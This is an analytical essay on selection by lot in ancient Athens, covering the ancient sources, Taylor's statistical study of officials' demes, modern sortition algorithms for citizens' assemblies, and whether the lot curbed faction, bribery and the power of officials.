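In Herodotus' invented debate, the Persian noble Otanes recommends the lot. He says that the rule of the people has "the loveliest name of all", *isonomia*, which translators often render as equality before the law. He treats the lot as only one part of that rule and does not explain what it adds to the others. Theseus, the legendary king of Athens, is more specific in Euripides' play *The Suppliants*. He says, in a line that Demont quotes, that the people reign by taking turns at annual terms. This gives them an equal share over time, however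 the city picks each year's officials.

Aristotle links the lot with democracy in two passages of the *Politics*. In one, he reports the accepted view that the lot is democratic and election oligarchic while explaining how to mix the two kinds of constitution. He treats the method of choice and the property requirement as separate, so a city can elect its officials, as oligarchies do, and still let poor men stand, as democracies do. In the other, which lists democratic features and exempts posts requiring skill from the lot, he says that democrats understand justice as equality by number, not by merit. They therefore want "all should rule over each, and each in his turn over all", which is again an equal share over time. The lot comes next in the list, followed by low property requirements or none. Lane (2024), in a lecture at Gresham College, pointed out that elections barely feature in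 this list and that it allows a small property requirement for office. On Lane's reading, it mattered more that everyone could vote in the Assembly and sit on a jury.

In Plato's *Laws*, a dialogue about founding a new city, the main speaker, an unnamed Athenian, distinguishes two kinds of equality that he considers nearly opposite. The first is equality of size, weight and number, which any lawgiver can apply by drawing lots. The second, which he considers better, gives more honour to those who deserve more, and it takes the judgement of Zeus to get it right. He still keeps a little of the lot in his city, to avoid the hostility of the people.

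Plato and the democrats seem to have agreed that the lot gave everyone in the draw the same chance whatever his merits, but they disagreed about whether merits ought to count. Supporters of the lot needed to claim only that any man who passed the scrutiny was good enough for a post with narrow duties and nine colleagues, not that all Athenians were equally able. The elected posts show that they did not believe even this weaker claim about every office. None of these passages recommends the lot as a way to make the Council resemble the people.

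### Equal portions and elite rivalry

Malkin and Blok trace the equality of the lot to something older than democracy. Malkin starts from the idea of a portion. Land, booty or meat belonged to the whole group before it was divided, and each member was due an equal piece. The Greeks drew lots for the pieces because they were never quite alike, as with the goats in the *Odyssey*. The citizens of Siphnos shared the income from the island's gold mines without a lottery, because every share was the same. Malkin concludes that the Greeks valued equal distribution and used the lot as a tool for it.

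On this account, the Greeks extended the idea from goods to political rights in the late sixth century. *Isomoiria*, an equal portion, became the model for *isonomia*, which Malkin reads as an equal portion of law. A man was entitled to his portion because he belonged to the group, regardless of his merits. In the *Iliad* Achilles protests that the coward and the hero get the same honour, and Malkin takes this as proof of the custom. A soldier in the poem also says that he is one of seven brothers and was chosen by lot to go to Troy. Any of his brothers could have gone in his place. Malkin calls this interchangeability and considers it perhaps the most important basis of Greek egalitarianism.

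The evidence for sharing out goods in this way is plentiful, but the step from goods to offices is much harder to document. Blok, in the second half of their joint article, explains why that step was difficult. A man cannot keep an office as he can a plot of land, and some boards have more power than others. Blok cites the Dutch psychologist Willem Hofstee, who found that people in modern Western societies easily accept a lottery for goods that nobody earns, but think it unjust for goods that normally go to the better qualified. Greek cities had traditionally awarded office on merit, birth or wealth, so by that standard a lottery for office ought to have seemed unjust.

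Blok thinks Solon introduced the draw for archons to calm the competition among leading men, not to establish political equality. Solon may have won them over by copying certain old families, who already used the lot to share out priesthoods among their members. The revival of the draw in 487 was also meant to calm this competition. By the time the Athenians applied the lot to citizens at large, a generation had grown used to seeing the highest officials chosen that way.

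Malkin and Blok's two accounts fit together if an old habit of dividing things by lot made the lot acceptable and local politics determined whether a city used it for offices. If equal portions of meat and land had led naturally to equal shares of office, far more cities should have filled offices by lot. Greeks in every region divided inheritances by lot, but Blok finds no secure case of a city other than Athens choosing officials that way before the second quarter of the fifth century. Argos became a democracy but left no trace of the practice, and Syracuse used it widely for only seven years. Many later democracies drew lots for their juries but elected their magistrates.

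### Hansen's doubt and the will of the gods

Hansen doubts that equality was the motive even in the developed democracy. In the passage Demont quotes about a ship of state without captains, he says the lot was meant to limit the power of officials and let everyone take a turn. The texts give him some support, since the most explicit statements connecting the lot with equality come from Plato and Aristotle, who were not democrats and may have been recording how critics summed up the system. But Otanes, who argues for democracy, praises equality and the lot together. Letting everyone take a turn also gives people an equal share over time. On Hansen's explanation, then, equal chance was probably not a goal in itself, but equality could still have been one of the Athenians' reasons.

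*Lot as a Democratic Device of Selection* (2009) describes the lot as an important expression of the Athenian democrats' commitment to equality and as more egalitarian than election. It also says the lot helped make the Council and the courts cross sections of the Assembly.

If the gods guided the draw, the lot gave hardly any equality, because the winner was the man they preferred. The nineteenth-century French historian Numa Denis Fustel de Coulanges, who thought the whole ancient city rested on religion, read the Athenian lot this way. Demont defends a milder version. His best evidence is another passage of the *Laws*, where the Athenian lists seven accepted claims to rule, among them noble birth, age, strength and knowledge. The seventh is the claim of the man who wins a draw, which the Athenian calls dear to the gods and most just.

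Hansen answered that no reliable source clearly proves a religious origin for choosing officials by lot. The *Laws* also contains evidence against Demont. When the Athenian discusses how to choose councillors, he associates the judgement of Zeus with honour according to merit, and he wants the citizens to pray that the gods will correct the lot, which would be unnecessary if the lot already expressed the gods' choice. The scrutiny also suggests that the lot was not treated as a divine choice, since Athenian examiners could reject a man it had picked.

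In 1627 the English clergyman Thomas Gataker, whom Malkin quotes, made the more general objection that a second draw usually gives a different result from the first, so a God who decided every draw would keep contradicting himself. The Athenians did hold their draws for office in a sanctuary, which probably lent authority to the results, but this did not make the lot a way of learning the gods' will.

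### Generals, treasurers and secretaries

In *From the Whole Citizen Body?* Taylor looked at where officials came from to test whether the lot spread office more evenly than elections did. An Athenian's full name included his deme, so inscriptions and histories that give an official's full name also show where his family had registered. Taylor divided the demes into those within about two hours' walk of the city and those in the rest of Attica.

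The Council quotas were the baseline for comparison. Of the 489 Council seats that Taylor could assign to one area or the other, 123 (25 per cent) belonged to demes near the city. If a post was spread evenly over the citizens, about a quarter of the men who held it should have come from those demes.

The demes near the city supplied 41 of the 111 generals in the sample (37 per cent) and 67 of the 250 treasurers (27 per cent). The treasurers were those of Athena and of a second temple fund, the treasury of the Other Gods. The two posts can reasonably be compared because both went mainly to rich men and Athens for a long time organised both by tribe. Dividing a board among the tribes did not guarantee a geographical spread, since every tribe had demes in or near the city. In 441/0 seven of the ten generals came from such demes.

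A gap between 37 and 25 per cent might be luck. To find out how likely that was, Taylor used the chi-square test, which measures how far a set of counts departs from what one would expect. A quarter of 111 generals is about 28 (27.92 on the exact proportion), which leaves 83.08 for the rest of Attica. For each area one takes the difference between the actual and the expected number, squares it and divides by the expected number, and then adds the two results:

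(41 − 27.92)² / 27.92 + (70 − 83.08)² / 83.08 = 8.19

A worse fit gives a larger total. If generals came from all over Attica in proportion to the population, chance alone would push the total above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so researchers conventionally treat a total above 3.84 as statistically significant. Taylor ran the same test on several other groups, including the men named on the surviving ballots for ostracism, a vote to exile one man for ten years.

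| Group | How the Athenians chose them | From demes near the city | Share | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generals | Election | 41 of 111 | 37 per cent | 8.19 |
| Candidates for ostracism | Vote | 47 of 102 | 46 per cent | 23.72 |
| Council secretaries before 363 | Election | 24 of 63 | 38 per cent | 5.60 |
| Council secretaries after 363 | Lot | 5 of 32 | 16 per cent | 1.54 |
| Treasurers | Lot | 67 of 250 | 27 per cent | 0.36 |
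| Jurors | Lot | 17 of 73 | 23 per cent | 0.13 |

Men from near the city are clearly overrepresented in all the groups that the Athenians chose by vote, but in none of those they chose by lot. Taylor concluded that the lot was more democratic in practice than voting.

In the table, the generals differ significantly from the citizen body and the treasurers do not, but this does not mean that the generals differ significantly from the treasurers. A direct test of 41 out of 111 against 67 out of 250 gives 3.77, just short of the threshold. The treasurers' figures also do not prove that the lot was perfectly even. With a sample of 250, the observed 27 per cent is compatible with a true share of about 21 to 32 per cent.

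The secretaries offer a better comparison, because Athens kept the post but changed how it was filled. Taylor compared each period with the citizen body, but the two periods can also be compared with each other. Of all 95 secretaries, 29 came from near the city. If the method had made no difference, one would expect about 19 of them among the 63 elected men and 10 among the 32 drawn by lot. The actual numbers were 24 and 5, which gives a chi-square of 5.05. A continuity correction, which makes the test stricter for small samples, lowers this to 4.05. Both figures are above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5 percent level.

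This is the best statistical evidence that the lot itself made a difference, but it depends on very few men. If one of the 27 allotted secretaries from the rest of Attica turned out to belong to a deme near the city, the uncorrected figure would fall to 3.68. At about the same time, the Athenians also opened the job to men outside the Council and lengthened the term to a full year, and some men who had wanted the short job may not have wanted the long one.

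It is also unclear why voting favoured men from near the city. Taylor suggests that voters knew them better and that their neighbours turned out to vote in greater numbers. This could well be true of the generals, whom the Assembly elected, but it is a weaker explanation for the secretaries. Taylor thinks the whole Council probably elected them, and Council seats were already divided among the demes in proportion to size. Neither the voters nor the possible candidates were weighted towards the city, so the bias must have come from something else, such as which councillors chose to stand or which attended often enough to become known. Taylor also found that the men who proposed decrees in the Assembly came from all over Attica, which counts against the idea that a city crowd dominated its meetings.

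Taylor's other explanation is that rich men enjoyed the contest. In 61 per cent of the 631 elections on record, the winner was a man known to have paid for warships, choruses or similar public services. This fits the idea that elections attracted the wealthy, though rich men are also the most likely to have left a record of their wealth. The secretaries add little evidence. Seven of the nine known to have been wealthy served while the post was elective, but two-thirds of all the secretaries in the sample did too, so one would expect six of the nine by chance.

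Generals could also be re-elected every year. Taylor accepts that this probably made the post more attractive to ambitious men from the city, so unlimited terms may account for part of the imbalance. The surviving evidence is also uneven, because inscriptions preserve whole boards of treasurers more often than whole boards of generals, and the generals whose demes are known may be the more famous ones.

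The most serious limit on Taylor's study is that men inherited their deme, so it does not necessarily show where they lived. Timarchus, the politician whom Aeschines prosecuted, belonged to the deme of Sphettos, outside the city, but had a house near the Acropolis. Demosthenes belonged to Paiania and owned property in the port of Piraeus. A treasurer from a distant deme might have lived near the treasury. Taylor's figures are good evidence that families from every part of Attica got a fair share of the allotted posts, but much weaker evidence that men who still lived in the villages did.

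### Equal among whom?

Women, slaves and resident foreigners had no tickets for the draw, so even within citizen families about half the adults could not be chosen. Malkin treats exclusion as part of the practice, since a draw marks out a group whose members are equal to one another and shuts out everybody else. The group could be of any size, and oligarchs could use the lot as easily as democrats. The Boeotian Confederacy, a league of cities north of Attica, drew its council by lot to represent its members equally and mix them together, and Blok remarks that this had nothing to do with democracy.

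Property classes raise the same problem inside the citizen body. Malkin replies that the men in an eligible class were still interchangeable, and that the Athenians could later extend the idea to everybody. He adds that a man could move up a class by getting richer, whereas he could not acquire noble birth. This is all true, but it shows only that equality among the eligible is compatible with almost any rule about who is eligible. A poor man in 487 gained nothing from the equal chances of the rich men who could become archon. By the 320s, the cost of serving was probably a bigger obstacle to poor men than the rules.

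The lot gave Athenians equal chances, but only among men who put themselves forward, and only within a tribe or a deme. How close they came to equal shares of office over time varied from post to post. The rule against repeated terms meant that at least half of the men who reached thirty had to sit on the Council at some point. But Athens had only nine archons a year and perhaps 500 men turning thirty, so even with no repeats only about one man in 55 could ever be an archon.

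Whether an allotted body resembled the people depended partly on its size. If 30 per cent of the volunteers for the Council were poor, a random draw of 500 would include between 130 and 170 poor men about nineteen times in twenty. If men from the coastal villages made up a twentieth of the candidates for a board of ten, a random draw would include none of them about six times in ten. The Council and the big juries could resemble the volunteers closely, while a single board of magistrates often did not. Deme quotas also fixed the Council's geographic makeup, which the lot alone would have matched only roughly.

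### Volunteers and quotas today

Modern citizens' assemblies are panels of randomly chosen people who study a public question and recommend a policy. Ireland has held them on same-sex marriage and abortion, and France on climate change. The organisers invite thousands of people at random and, like the Athenians, draw from those who volunteer, but they try to correct for who comes forward.

Even giving everyone an equal chance of being invited to a citizens' assembly takes some calculation. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) describes a German assembly on nutrition whose organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters to no more than 80 municipalities while giving every resident of Germany the same chance of receiving one. They had to limit the number of municipalities because these hold the population registers, much as the demes kept the lists of Athenian citizens.

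The people who accept are never a cross section of the population, so the organisers set quotas for age, gender, education, region and so on. These quotas conflict with equal chances. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (2021), by Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, gives the example of a panel that must be half women when three-quarters of the volunteers are men. With 100 volunteers for 20 places, 10 of the 75 men get in (13 per cent) and 10 of the 25 women (40 per cent). According to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025), the need to correct a skewed pool makes exactly equal chances mathematically impossible. Organisers can only narrow the gap between the volunteers with the best and worst chances.

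Modern assemblies thus give up some equality of chance to resemble the population. The Athenians set quotas only for tribes and demes, paid councillors and jurors, and otherwise accepted whatever mixture of rich and poor turned up.

Athenians could at least watch the cubes drop, while a computer usually chooses a modern panel. Flanigan and colleagues suggest a way to make the draw visible again. The organisers list 1,000 acceptable panels, number them from 000 to 999 and publish the list without names. Volunteers can work out their chances by counting the panels that include them. The organisers then draw the three digits in public with lottery balls. In tests on eleven real selections, the researchers could always build a list that almost exactly preserved the fairest possible chances.

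Two draws can give every volunteer the same chance and still differ in how random they are. If four people, A, B, C and D, volunteer for two places, the organisers could toss a coin, with heads for A and B and tails for C and D, or they could draw one of the six possible pairs at random. Each person has a 50 per cent chance under either method. With the coin, however, A always serves with B, and anyone who wants to influence the panel has only two possible pairs to prepare for. The Athenian jury machines had a milder form of this defect because they accepted or rejected five men at a time.

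Entropy measures this difference. For equally likely outcomes, it is the number of coin tosses that would produce as many possibilities, so the coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the draw among six pairs has about 2.6. According to *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026), the existing selection software makes volunteers' chances as equal as possible but chooses among only a few panels, so whether one volunteer is selected can depend closely on whether another is. Many different lotteries also give the same individual chances, and technical details of the software determine which one the organisers use.

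De Azevedo and Gölz instead give every panel that meets the quotas the same probability, which is the most random choice possible under those quotas. Drawing panels at random from the volunteers until one met the quotas would do this, but it would take far too long, so they wrote a faster algorithm that reaches the same result. It drew a panel in 78 of 86 real selections, most of them from organisations in Britain, Canada and Australia.

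They also tried leaving out one quota at a time, to see whether the panels would meet it by chance. The older software chose from only a few panels, and often none of them met the missing quota, so the chance was exactly zero. The maximally random panels met it more often. This matters because organisers can set quotas only for characteristics they have thought of and can measure.

The extra randomness made volunteers' chances somewhat less equal. Over 47 selections, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had an average chance of 3.4 per cent under the most random method, against 8 per cent under a method designed to help that person. De Azevedo and Gölz therefore also built a version that keeps a fairer set of chances fixed and makes the draw as random as those chances allow. It is slow, and it finished only 48 of the 86 selections when they set it to match the chances from the method designed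 to help the least likely volunteer.

The conflict comes from overlapping quotas. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that when there is only one kind of quota, with exact numbers, the most random method is to draw the required number separately from each group, which gives everyone in a group the same chance. The Athenian Council had one kind of quota, a fixed number of seats for each deme. Each deme may have drawn its councillors one by one from its own volunteers, though no source confirms this. If so, no lottery that respected the deme quotas could have been more random.

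## Whether the lot limited faction, bribery and the power of officials

Many modern admirers of the Athenian lot value it less for its equality than for the trouble they think it prevented. In *Why lot*, Caserta, Pluchino and colleagues argue that the Athenians used it mainly to fight factionalism, in which groups tighten their internal bonds to gain power over others, and that it worked. They point out that officials served for one year and could rarely hold the same post again, which gave factions no time to become established, and that Cleisthenes used a lottery to put men from distant regions into the same tribe. But a city could also limit elected officials to one year, so the short terms support the case for rotation rather than for the lot.

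The claim that the lot limited faction, bribery and the power of officials combines three narrower claims, and the evidence for each is different. The first is that rivals have less to fight over if nobody can win an office by defeating someone else. The second is that nobody can buy the result of a draw that nobody controls. The third is that men who owe their posts to luck are too weak to challenge the Assembly.

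### Rivalry for office

Contests for office damaged Athens in the years after Solon's reforms. According to Aristotle, the Athenians had four quiet years and then quarrelled so badly that they could not choose an archon, and the same thing happened four years later. They then elected Damasias, who stayed in office for two years and two months until his opponents drove him out by force. As a compromise, they appointed ten archons for the following year: five nobles, three farmers and two craftsmen.

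This complicates the claim, because Solon had supposedly just introduced a draw among nominated candidates. Headlam, in *Election by Lot at Athens*, concluded that the Athenians must have returned to direct election by then, and Blok also thinks Solon's draw lasted only a few years. But Headlam inferred the return to voting from the quarrels, so it would be circular to cite them as evidence that voting caused them.

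The reform of 487 is a better test. Blok explains how it could have calmed rivalry among leading men. An election ranks the candidates in public and shows the loser that his fellow citizens prefer another man, while a draw ranks nobody and cannot be affected by friendship or hatred. The reform also made the archonship a poor goal for a politician, because a nominee's chance fell from nine in forty (22.5 per cent) under Solon's rules to 1.8 per cent with 500 candidates for nine posts. Headlam thought that each tribe had probably put up ten men, not fifty, which would make the chance 9 per cent.

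Ambitious men went on competing elsewhere, and the elected generalship became the post they most wanted. In the year of the reform the Athenians ostracised Megacles, a relative of Cleisthenes, and within a few years they also exiled Xanthippus, the father of Pericles, and the statesman Aristides. The draw seems to have removed rivalry from one office without much reducing it in the city as a whole.

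Isocrates' remarks do not help the case for the lot either. In *Panathenaicus* he praises earlier Athenians for making their offices "not prizes to fight for", but credits the tribes and demes that selected the candidates beforehand. In *Areopagiticus* he gives another reason, that men were frugal then and did not expect to profit from office. In his own day, he says, it was hard to find anyone who was not begging for a post. If he was right, the lot had not ended the competition. But Headlam gave little weight to Isocrates on historical fact, and Rhodes's evidence that some demes could not fill their Council seats suggests that some posts drew little competition. Competition may have varied by post, since men had reason to want the ones that paid.

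Headlam doubted that elections in Athens had ever been party contests. The Assembly could reverse any decision at its next meeting. Even if voters filled the board of generals with supporters of a war, the Assembly could still make peace, and the generals would have to carry it out. The city also chose leaders of opposing parties for the same mission to Philip of Macedon. On this view, politicians fought over policy in the Assembly, where speakers were not chosen by lot, so changing how the city filled its offices could not have reduced that conflict.

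Aristotle comes closest among ancient writers to saying that a city adopted the lot to stop a contest for office. In the *Politics*, while listing the causes of constitutional change, he says that Heraea, a small city in Arcadia, in southern Greece, replaced elections with the lot because the winners were "those who solicited votes". The Historian's Hut's *Ancient Heraea's Chance Battle Against Bribery* (2024) quotes this translation and takes the phrase to mean bribery. Taylor, in *From the Whole Citizen Body?*, translates Aristotle's word as "intrigue", which could cover any kind of canvassing. Aristotle does not say whether the change worked.

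Italian cities stated more plainly than Athens that they used the lot to limit conflict. Caserta and colleagues cite a Parma statute of 1233 that introduced a lot to avoid disputes, and the debates in Florence in 1328, when the citizens recovered the right to choose their own government and wanted to be rid of factions. When a man's name was drawn, the Florentines also barred his relatives from being picked for the same office. No such ban is known from Athens. In three nearly complete lists of a tribe's councillors, Headlam found two pairs of brothers and a father and son who served together, and he did not believe this was a coincidence. They had probably volunteered together in demes with few other candidates.

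A lottery can also break up factions directly by mixing their members. Demont describes a Hellenistic inscription from Nakone, a small town in Sicily. After a civil conflict there, arbitrators from the city of Segesta listed thirty leading partisans on each side, put each side's names in a separate urn and drew one name from each urn to form pairs. Each pair, together with three other citizens also drawn by lot, became a group of "brothers". The arbitrators then divided the rest of the citizens into groups of five. This procedure resembles Cleisthenes' mixing of the tribes more than it does the yearly draws for office. The inscription does not record how long the peace lasted.

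### Buying a place or a verdict

Nobody could sell the result of a fair draw, because nobody controlled it. Athenians who wanted to buy a post or a verdict therefore had to bribe the people involved in the draw.

Aristotle says that Anytus was the first man to bribe a jury. He had commanded the force sent to save Pylos, an Athenian fort in Spartan territory, and when he was prosecuted for losing it, he paid the jurors to acquit him. If Carawan is right that jurors in this period sat in the same court for long stretches, Anytus could have found out whom to pay. Taylor notes that the orator Lysias accused another man, Ergocles, of bribing jurors. Both cases predate the method of drawing each day's jurors that Aristotle describes.

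The later system made bribing jurors much more expensive. Suppose a defendant wanted fifty extra votes in a court of 500. If he knew the court's members in advance, he had to pay fifty men. If officials drew the 500 that morning from the whole panel of 6,000, about one in twelve of the men he bribed would end up in his court, so he had to pay about 600, any of whom might report him. No surviving evidence shows whether bribery declined.

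The sale of offices by demes shows that a lot does little to prevent corruption when the pool is small. Aristotle does not explain how a deme could sell a post that it was supposed to fill by lot. The simplest way would have been for its members to agree to enter only the buyer's name in the draw. A few dozen villagers could have kept such an agreement much more easily than a whole tribe. That is presumably why the city moved these draws to the tribes, and Taylor also thinks the larger unit left less opportunity for corruption. The city left the Council seats with the demes, although the Council mattered more than any board of magistrates. Some demes struggled to fill those seats, so they may have had little to sell.

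Aeschines claimed that his rival Demosthenes had got onto the Council dishonestly for the year of the peace with Philip. Taylor takes this to mean that Demosthenes had bribed other men of his deme not to stand. Headlam did not believe the charge. He thought that Aeschines mentioned it too briefly for a serious accusation and was probably just annoyed at his rival's good luck. Such bribery would have worked when few men stood. If twelve came forward for eleven seats, a candidate could make certain of one by paying a single rival to withdraw, but he had little need to cheat because he already had an eleven-in-twelve chance.

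There is even less evidence of bribery in elections, little more than a hint in Aristophanes that rich men could manipulate them. This surprised Taylor, because Athenians constantly accused one another of taking money to speak in the Assembly, propose decrees or betray the city on an embassy. Taylor suggests that it was hard to get enough men to raise their hands for one candidate, and that anyone with money to spend on the Assembly would have done better to spend it on a decree.

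This weakens the argument that the lot kept bribery out of appointments, since the best-attested sales involve posts that the demes were meant to fill by lot. But comparing allotted posts with elected ones is not quite fair, because Athens had many more allotted posts and held its elections in front of thousands of people. A small town that elected its market inspectors might have had the same problem as Heraea.

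Headlam also argued that the lot made it harder for officials to steal. The draw put together men who did not know one another, and a one-year term was too short for them to develop the trust that joint fraud requires. He thought elected officials tended to serve the people who had put them in office, as in the late Roman Republic and the America of his own day. He took the frequent corruption trials in Athens as a sign of vigilance, because officials are seldom caught where stealing is habitual.

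It is plausible that the lot made collusion harder by putting strangers on the same board, but ten elected men, one from each tribe, might also have been strangers. Trials are poor evidence for or against corruption. The speechwriter Antiphon says that the Athenians once executed all but one of the treasurers of the Greeks for embezzlement, and later discovered that they had been innocent.

### Officials too weak to rule

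Headlam's main thesis was about power. He wanted to know why friends and enemies of democracy agreed that it required the lot. He argued that democracy, for the Greeks, meant that the people met in one place and governed directly instead of choosing a government. In his view they ruled much as an absolute king does, with officials as servants and popular speakers as favourites, and such a ruler cannot tolerate another strong body in the state, even one it has elected.

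The Council mattered most because it prepared everything that the Assembly discussed. Headlam thought that if the city's leading men had sat on it year after year, they would have become the real government, and the Assembly could only have accepted or rejected their proposals. A Council of ordinary men who changed every year had no policy of its own. In Headlam's words, the lot made every office "nothing more than a committee of the Assembly".

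He illustrated this with a decree of 325 about an expedition to found a colony on the Adriatic. The Assembly ordered the Council to supervise the preparations and to stay in session on the quay until the ships had sailed. The Council could add to the decree if something was missing, but it could not change anything the people had decided. The Assembly also elected ten men to supervise the preparations alongside the Council.

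Headlam found the same pattern in the courts. A Roman praetor, the magistrate in charge of lawsuits, had enough authority to settle difficult points of law. An Athenian magistrate drawn by lot did not, so he passed the whole case to the jurors, who gave a verdict without explaining it. Athens therefore developed no body of precedent or class of expert lawyers that could have limited the people's power.

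Later scholars have accepted much of Headlam's argument. Reginald Macan, who reviewed his book in 1892, agreed that the lot served the sovereignty of the whole people. The blog Equality by Lot quotes Macan's summary of the lot's two purposes, which were to secure rotation and to create bodies that "represented the sovran people". It argues that Macan was reinterpreting Headlam on representation. Hansen's explanation, that the Athenians wanted no captains on their ship of state, is close to Headlam's. Malkin notes that Headlam covered only Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries.

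It is hard to separate the effect of the lot from everything else that kept officials obedient. Headlam himself supplies the best counter-example in the elected generals, who gained so little independence that he was astonished. If the Assembly could control even them, its frequent meetings, its votes on officials' conduct and the audits must have done much to keep officials in check. But the elected treasurers of the fourth century did gain a hold over finance that no board drawn by lot is known to have had. Election seems to have allowed officials to become powerful without guaranteeing it.

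The Areopagus provides another partial test, because its members were former archons who sat for life. Aristotle says that it dominated the city for about seventeen years after the Persian Wars, though its influence slowly declined. When the wars ended in 479, no more than about 70 of its members could have become archons by lot. By 462, when Ephialtes took away most of its powers, the number could have been up to 225, less those who had died. The timing fits Headlam's thesis that a body becomes weaker as men chosen by lot replace elected ones. But Ephialtes still had to strip the Areopagus of those powers by law, after first prosecuting many of its members.

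If the lot weakened officials, the power they lost went partly to the Assembly's regular speakers. These speakers could lead the city for decades without a scrutiny or an audit, and their main risk was prosecution for an illegal proposal. Headlam regarded leadership in the Assembly as an open competition for ability, though he admitted that the ability was not always of the best kind.

### The coups of 411 and 404

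The Athenians were choosing most of their officials by lot when oligarchs overthrew the democracy in 411 and again in 404. Both times the decisive step was a vote in the Assembly.

In 411, after Athens had lost its army in Sicily, the oligarchs' supporters persuaded the Assembly that the king of Persia was more likely to become an ally if the city gave up democracy. The Assembly elected twenty men to join ten existing commissioners and draft proposals. They first proposed that the Council's presiding committee must put any motion for the city's safety to the vote. They then abolished prosecutions for illegal proposals, which removed the main legal defence against the changes that followed. The oligarchs dissolved the Council a month before its term ended, and Aristotle records no resistance from the councillors. They replaced it with a Council of 400, taken from candidates whom the tribes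 had selected.

About a century earlier, the Spartan king Cleomenes had tried to dissolve the Council of that time. Its members resisted, and the people besieged him on the Acropolis for two days. Two cases in such different circumstances are not enough to prove anything, but if Headlam is right that the lot kept the Council weak, the Council was also weak against men who wanted to abolish it.

After Athens lost the war in 404, the Spartan commander Lysander backed the oligarchs. Aristotle says that the Assembly voted for oligarchy out of sheer intimidation. The new rulers, the Thirty, then appointed a Council of 500 and the other magistrates from a thousand preselected candidates.

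Political clubs, which were groups of upper-class friends, took part in the second coup, and Thucydides mentions similar groups in his account of the first. According to Taylor, they existed to support their members in lawsuits and elections. Long before the coups, Cleisthenes lost to his rival Isagoras in the clubs and then turned to the people for support. Later writers say that the followers of Alcibiades and Nicias joined forces to have Hyperbolus ostracised, though some historians doubt the story. In each case the clubs were trying to win votes or verdicts. The sources do not describe a club rigging a draw for office, so the lot may well have kept them out of the minor posts, though they did not need those posts to overthrow the constitution.

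The two coups followed military disasters, so it would be unfair to blame the lot for them. The democracy fell in 411, 51 years after Ephialtes' reforms, and once restored in 403 it lasted another 81 years, until Macedon ended it. Aristotle says in the *Politics* that democracies suffer from conflict between the people and the oligarchs but hardly ever from conflict among the people themselves, though he does not connect this with the lot.

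### Isocrates and the enemies of democracy

Isocrates thought that the lot could put the constitution's enemies into office. In *Areopagiticus* he claims that earlier Athenians chose the best men for each post and considered this more democratic than drawing lots. In their view, chance would often give offices to supporters of oligarchy, whereas the people could choose the men most loyal to the constitution.

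He had a point, since a draw does not distinguish democrats from oligarchs, and two coups had shown that some Athenian citizens wanted to end the democracy. But he was not neutral, because the system he praised would have left office to men with leisure and sufficient means. His argument also assumes that voters can recognise a loyal democrat and will prefer him. The Assembly had voted for oligarchy in 411, although under pressure. Soon after the democracy returned in 403, voters elected Rhinon as general, although he had been one of the ten men who governed the city in the last months of the oligarchy. He had earned their trust by helping to make peace.

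The Athenians dealt with the danger through the scrutiny. Headlam argued that it was originally a simple check on legal qualifications, and that only after the coups did accusers abuse it to keep out men they suspected of oligarchic views. In one case a speaker argued that if a man who had served in the cavalry under the Thirty could not sit on the Council, a man who had done worse could not become an archon. The examiners were now making the kind of political judgement that Isocrates wanted from voters, but only about the men the lot had picked.

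### Deciding without reasons

The political theorists Oliver Dowlen and Peter Stone have developed a general account of the uses of lotteries. Caserta and colleagues cite Dowlen on concentrated power and Stone on corruption, but both theorists start from the fact that a lottery decides without reasons. People who choose an official may have good reasons, such as his honesty or experience, or bad ones, such as a bribe, a family tie or a threat, but a draw ignores them all. Dowlen calls this the "blind break", and Stone says that a lottery "sanitises" a decision.

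A lottery ignores both good and bad reasons for choosing an official, so it is worth using when the bad ones, such as bribery or faction, are the greater danger. That is most likely when people cannot keep them out in any other way, and when everybody in the pool would do the job well enough for the good reasons to matter little. Most Athenian magistracies fit this description fairly well, with their narrow duties and boards of ten. The generalship did not, and the Athenians elected their generals. Isocrates complained about a drawback of the lottery, which is that it ignores loyalty to the constitution, a good reason for choosing someone.

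The blind break covers only the draw itself. People still had reasons, good and bad, for deciding who entered the pool and whether to accept the man drawn. The Athenians used these stages to keep out men who had mistreated their parents or deserted from the army. The demes that sold offices, the Thirty with their thousand chosen candidates and the accusers who misused the scrutiny all exploited the same stages. A contributor to the discussion under Equality by Lot's *The Blind Break, the Invisible Hand and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2014) adds that only a simple draw involves no reasons, because a draw with quotas selects by categories that somebody chose in advance. Athens' tribal and deme seats were quotas of this kind, though a man inherited his tribe and could not easily change it.

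### The odds of capturing an office

How much a faction could gain from a fair draw depends on its share of the pool and on the number of places. Suppose that a group makes up 40 per cent of the pool and that each place is a separate draw. It has a 40 per cent chance of winning a single post. To control a board of ten it needs at least six places. There are 210 ways to choose which six places it wins, so the chance of exactly six is

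210 × 0.4⁶ × 0.6⁴ = 11.1 per cent

The chances of seven, eight, nine and ten places, worked out in the same way, add another 5.5 per cent, which makes about 17 per cent in all. The same method gives the other figures:

| Group's share of the pool | Wins a single post | Wins a majority on a board of ten | Wins a majority of a Council of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 0.015 per cent | Practically never |
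| 30 per cent | 30 per cent | 4.7 per cent | Practically never |
| 40 per cent | 40 per cent | 17 per cent | About once in 400,000 draws |
| 60 per cent | 60 per cent | 63 per cent | Practically always |

For an Athenian board with one man from each tribe, the calculation is exact if the group has the same share of every tribe's pool. If its members all belong to a few tribes, its chance of a majority is lower. A group that made up the whole pool in four of the ten tribes and had nobody in the other six would always win four places and never a majority.

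Compared with an election, a draw limits a large group and helps a small one. If 60 per cent of voters agree on ten candidates, they can elect all ten, but in a draw they would win every place less than once in a hundred years. A group with 10 per cent of the voters would normally win nothing in an election, but in a draw it would fill a single post about one year in ten. This makes Isocrates' fear reasonable for a powerful post with one holder and exaggerated for a large body. The allotted post closest to a powerful single office was the Council's daily presidency, which lasted only a night and a day.

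A group that rarely wins a majority on any particular board will still often win one somewhere. If Athens had thirty boards of ten, a group with 40 per cent of the candidates in every pool would have a majority on about five boards in an average year, though usually not the same five each time.

A group can also increase its share of the pool by getting its members to volunteer. Suppose a group contains a tenth of the citizens and all its members enter the draw, but only one in six other citizens does. The group then makes up 40 per cent of the pool rather than 10 per cent, and its chance of controlling a board of ten rises from 0.015 per cent to 17 per cent. A fair draw does not prevent this, and the city could counter it only by persuading more of the others to volunteer, for example by paying officials.

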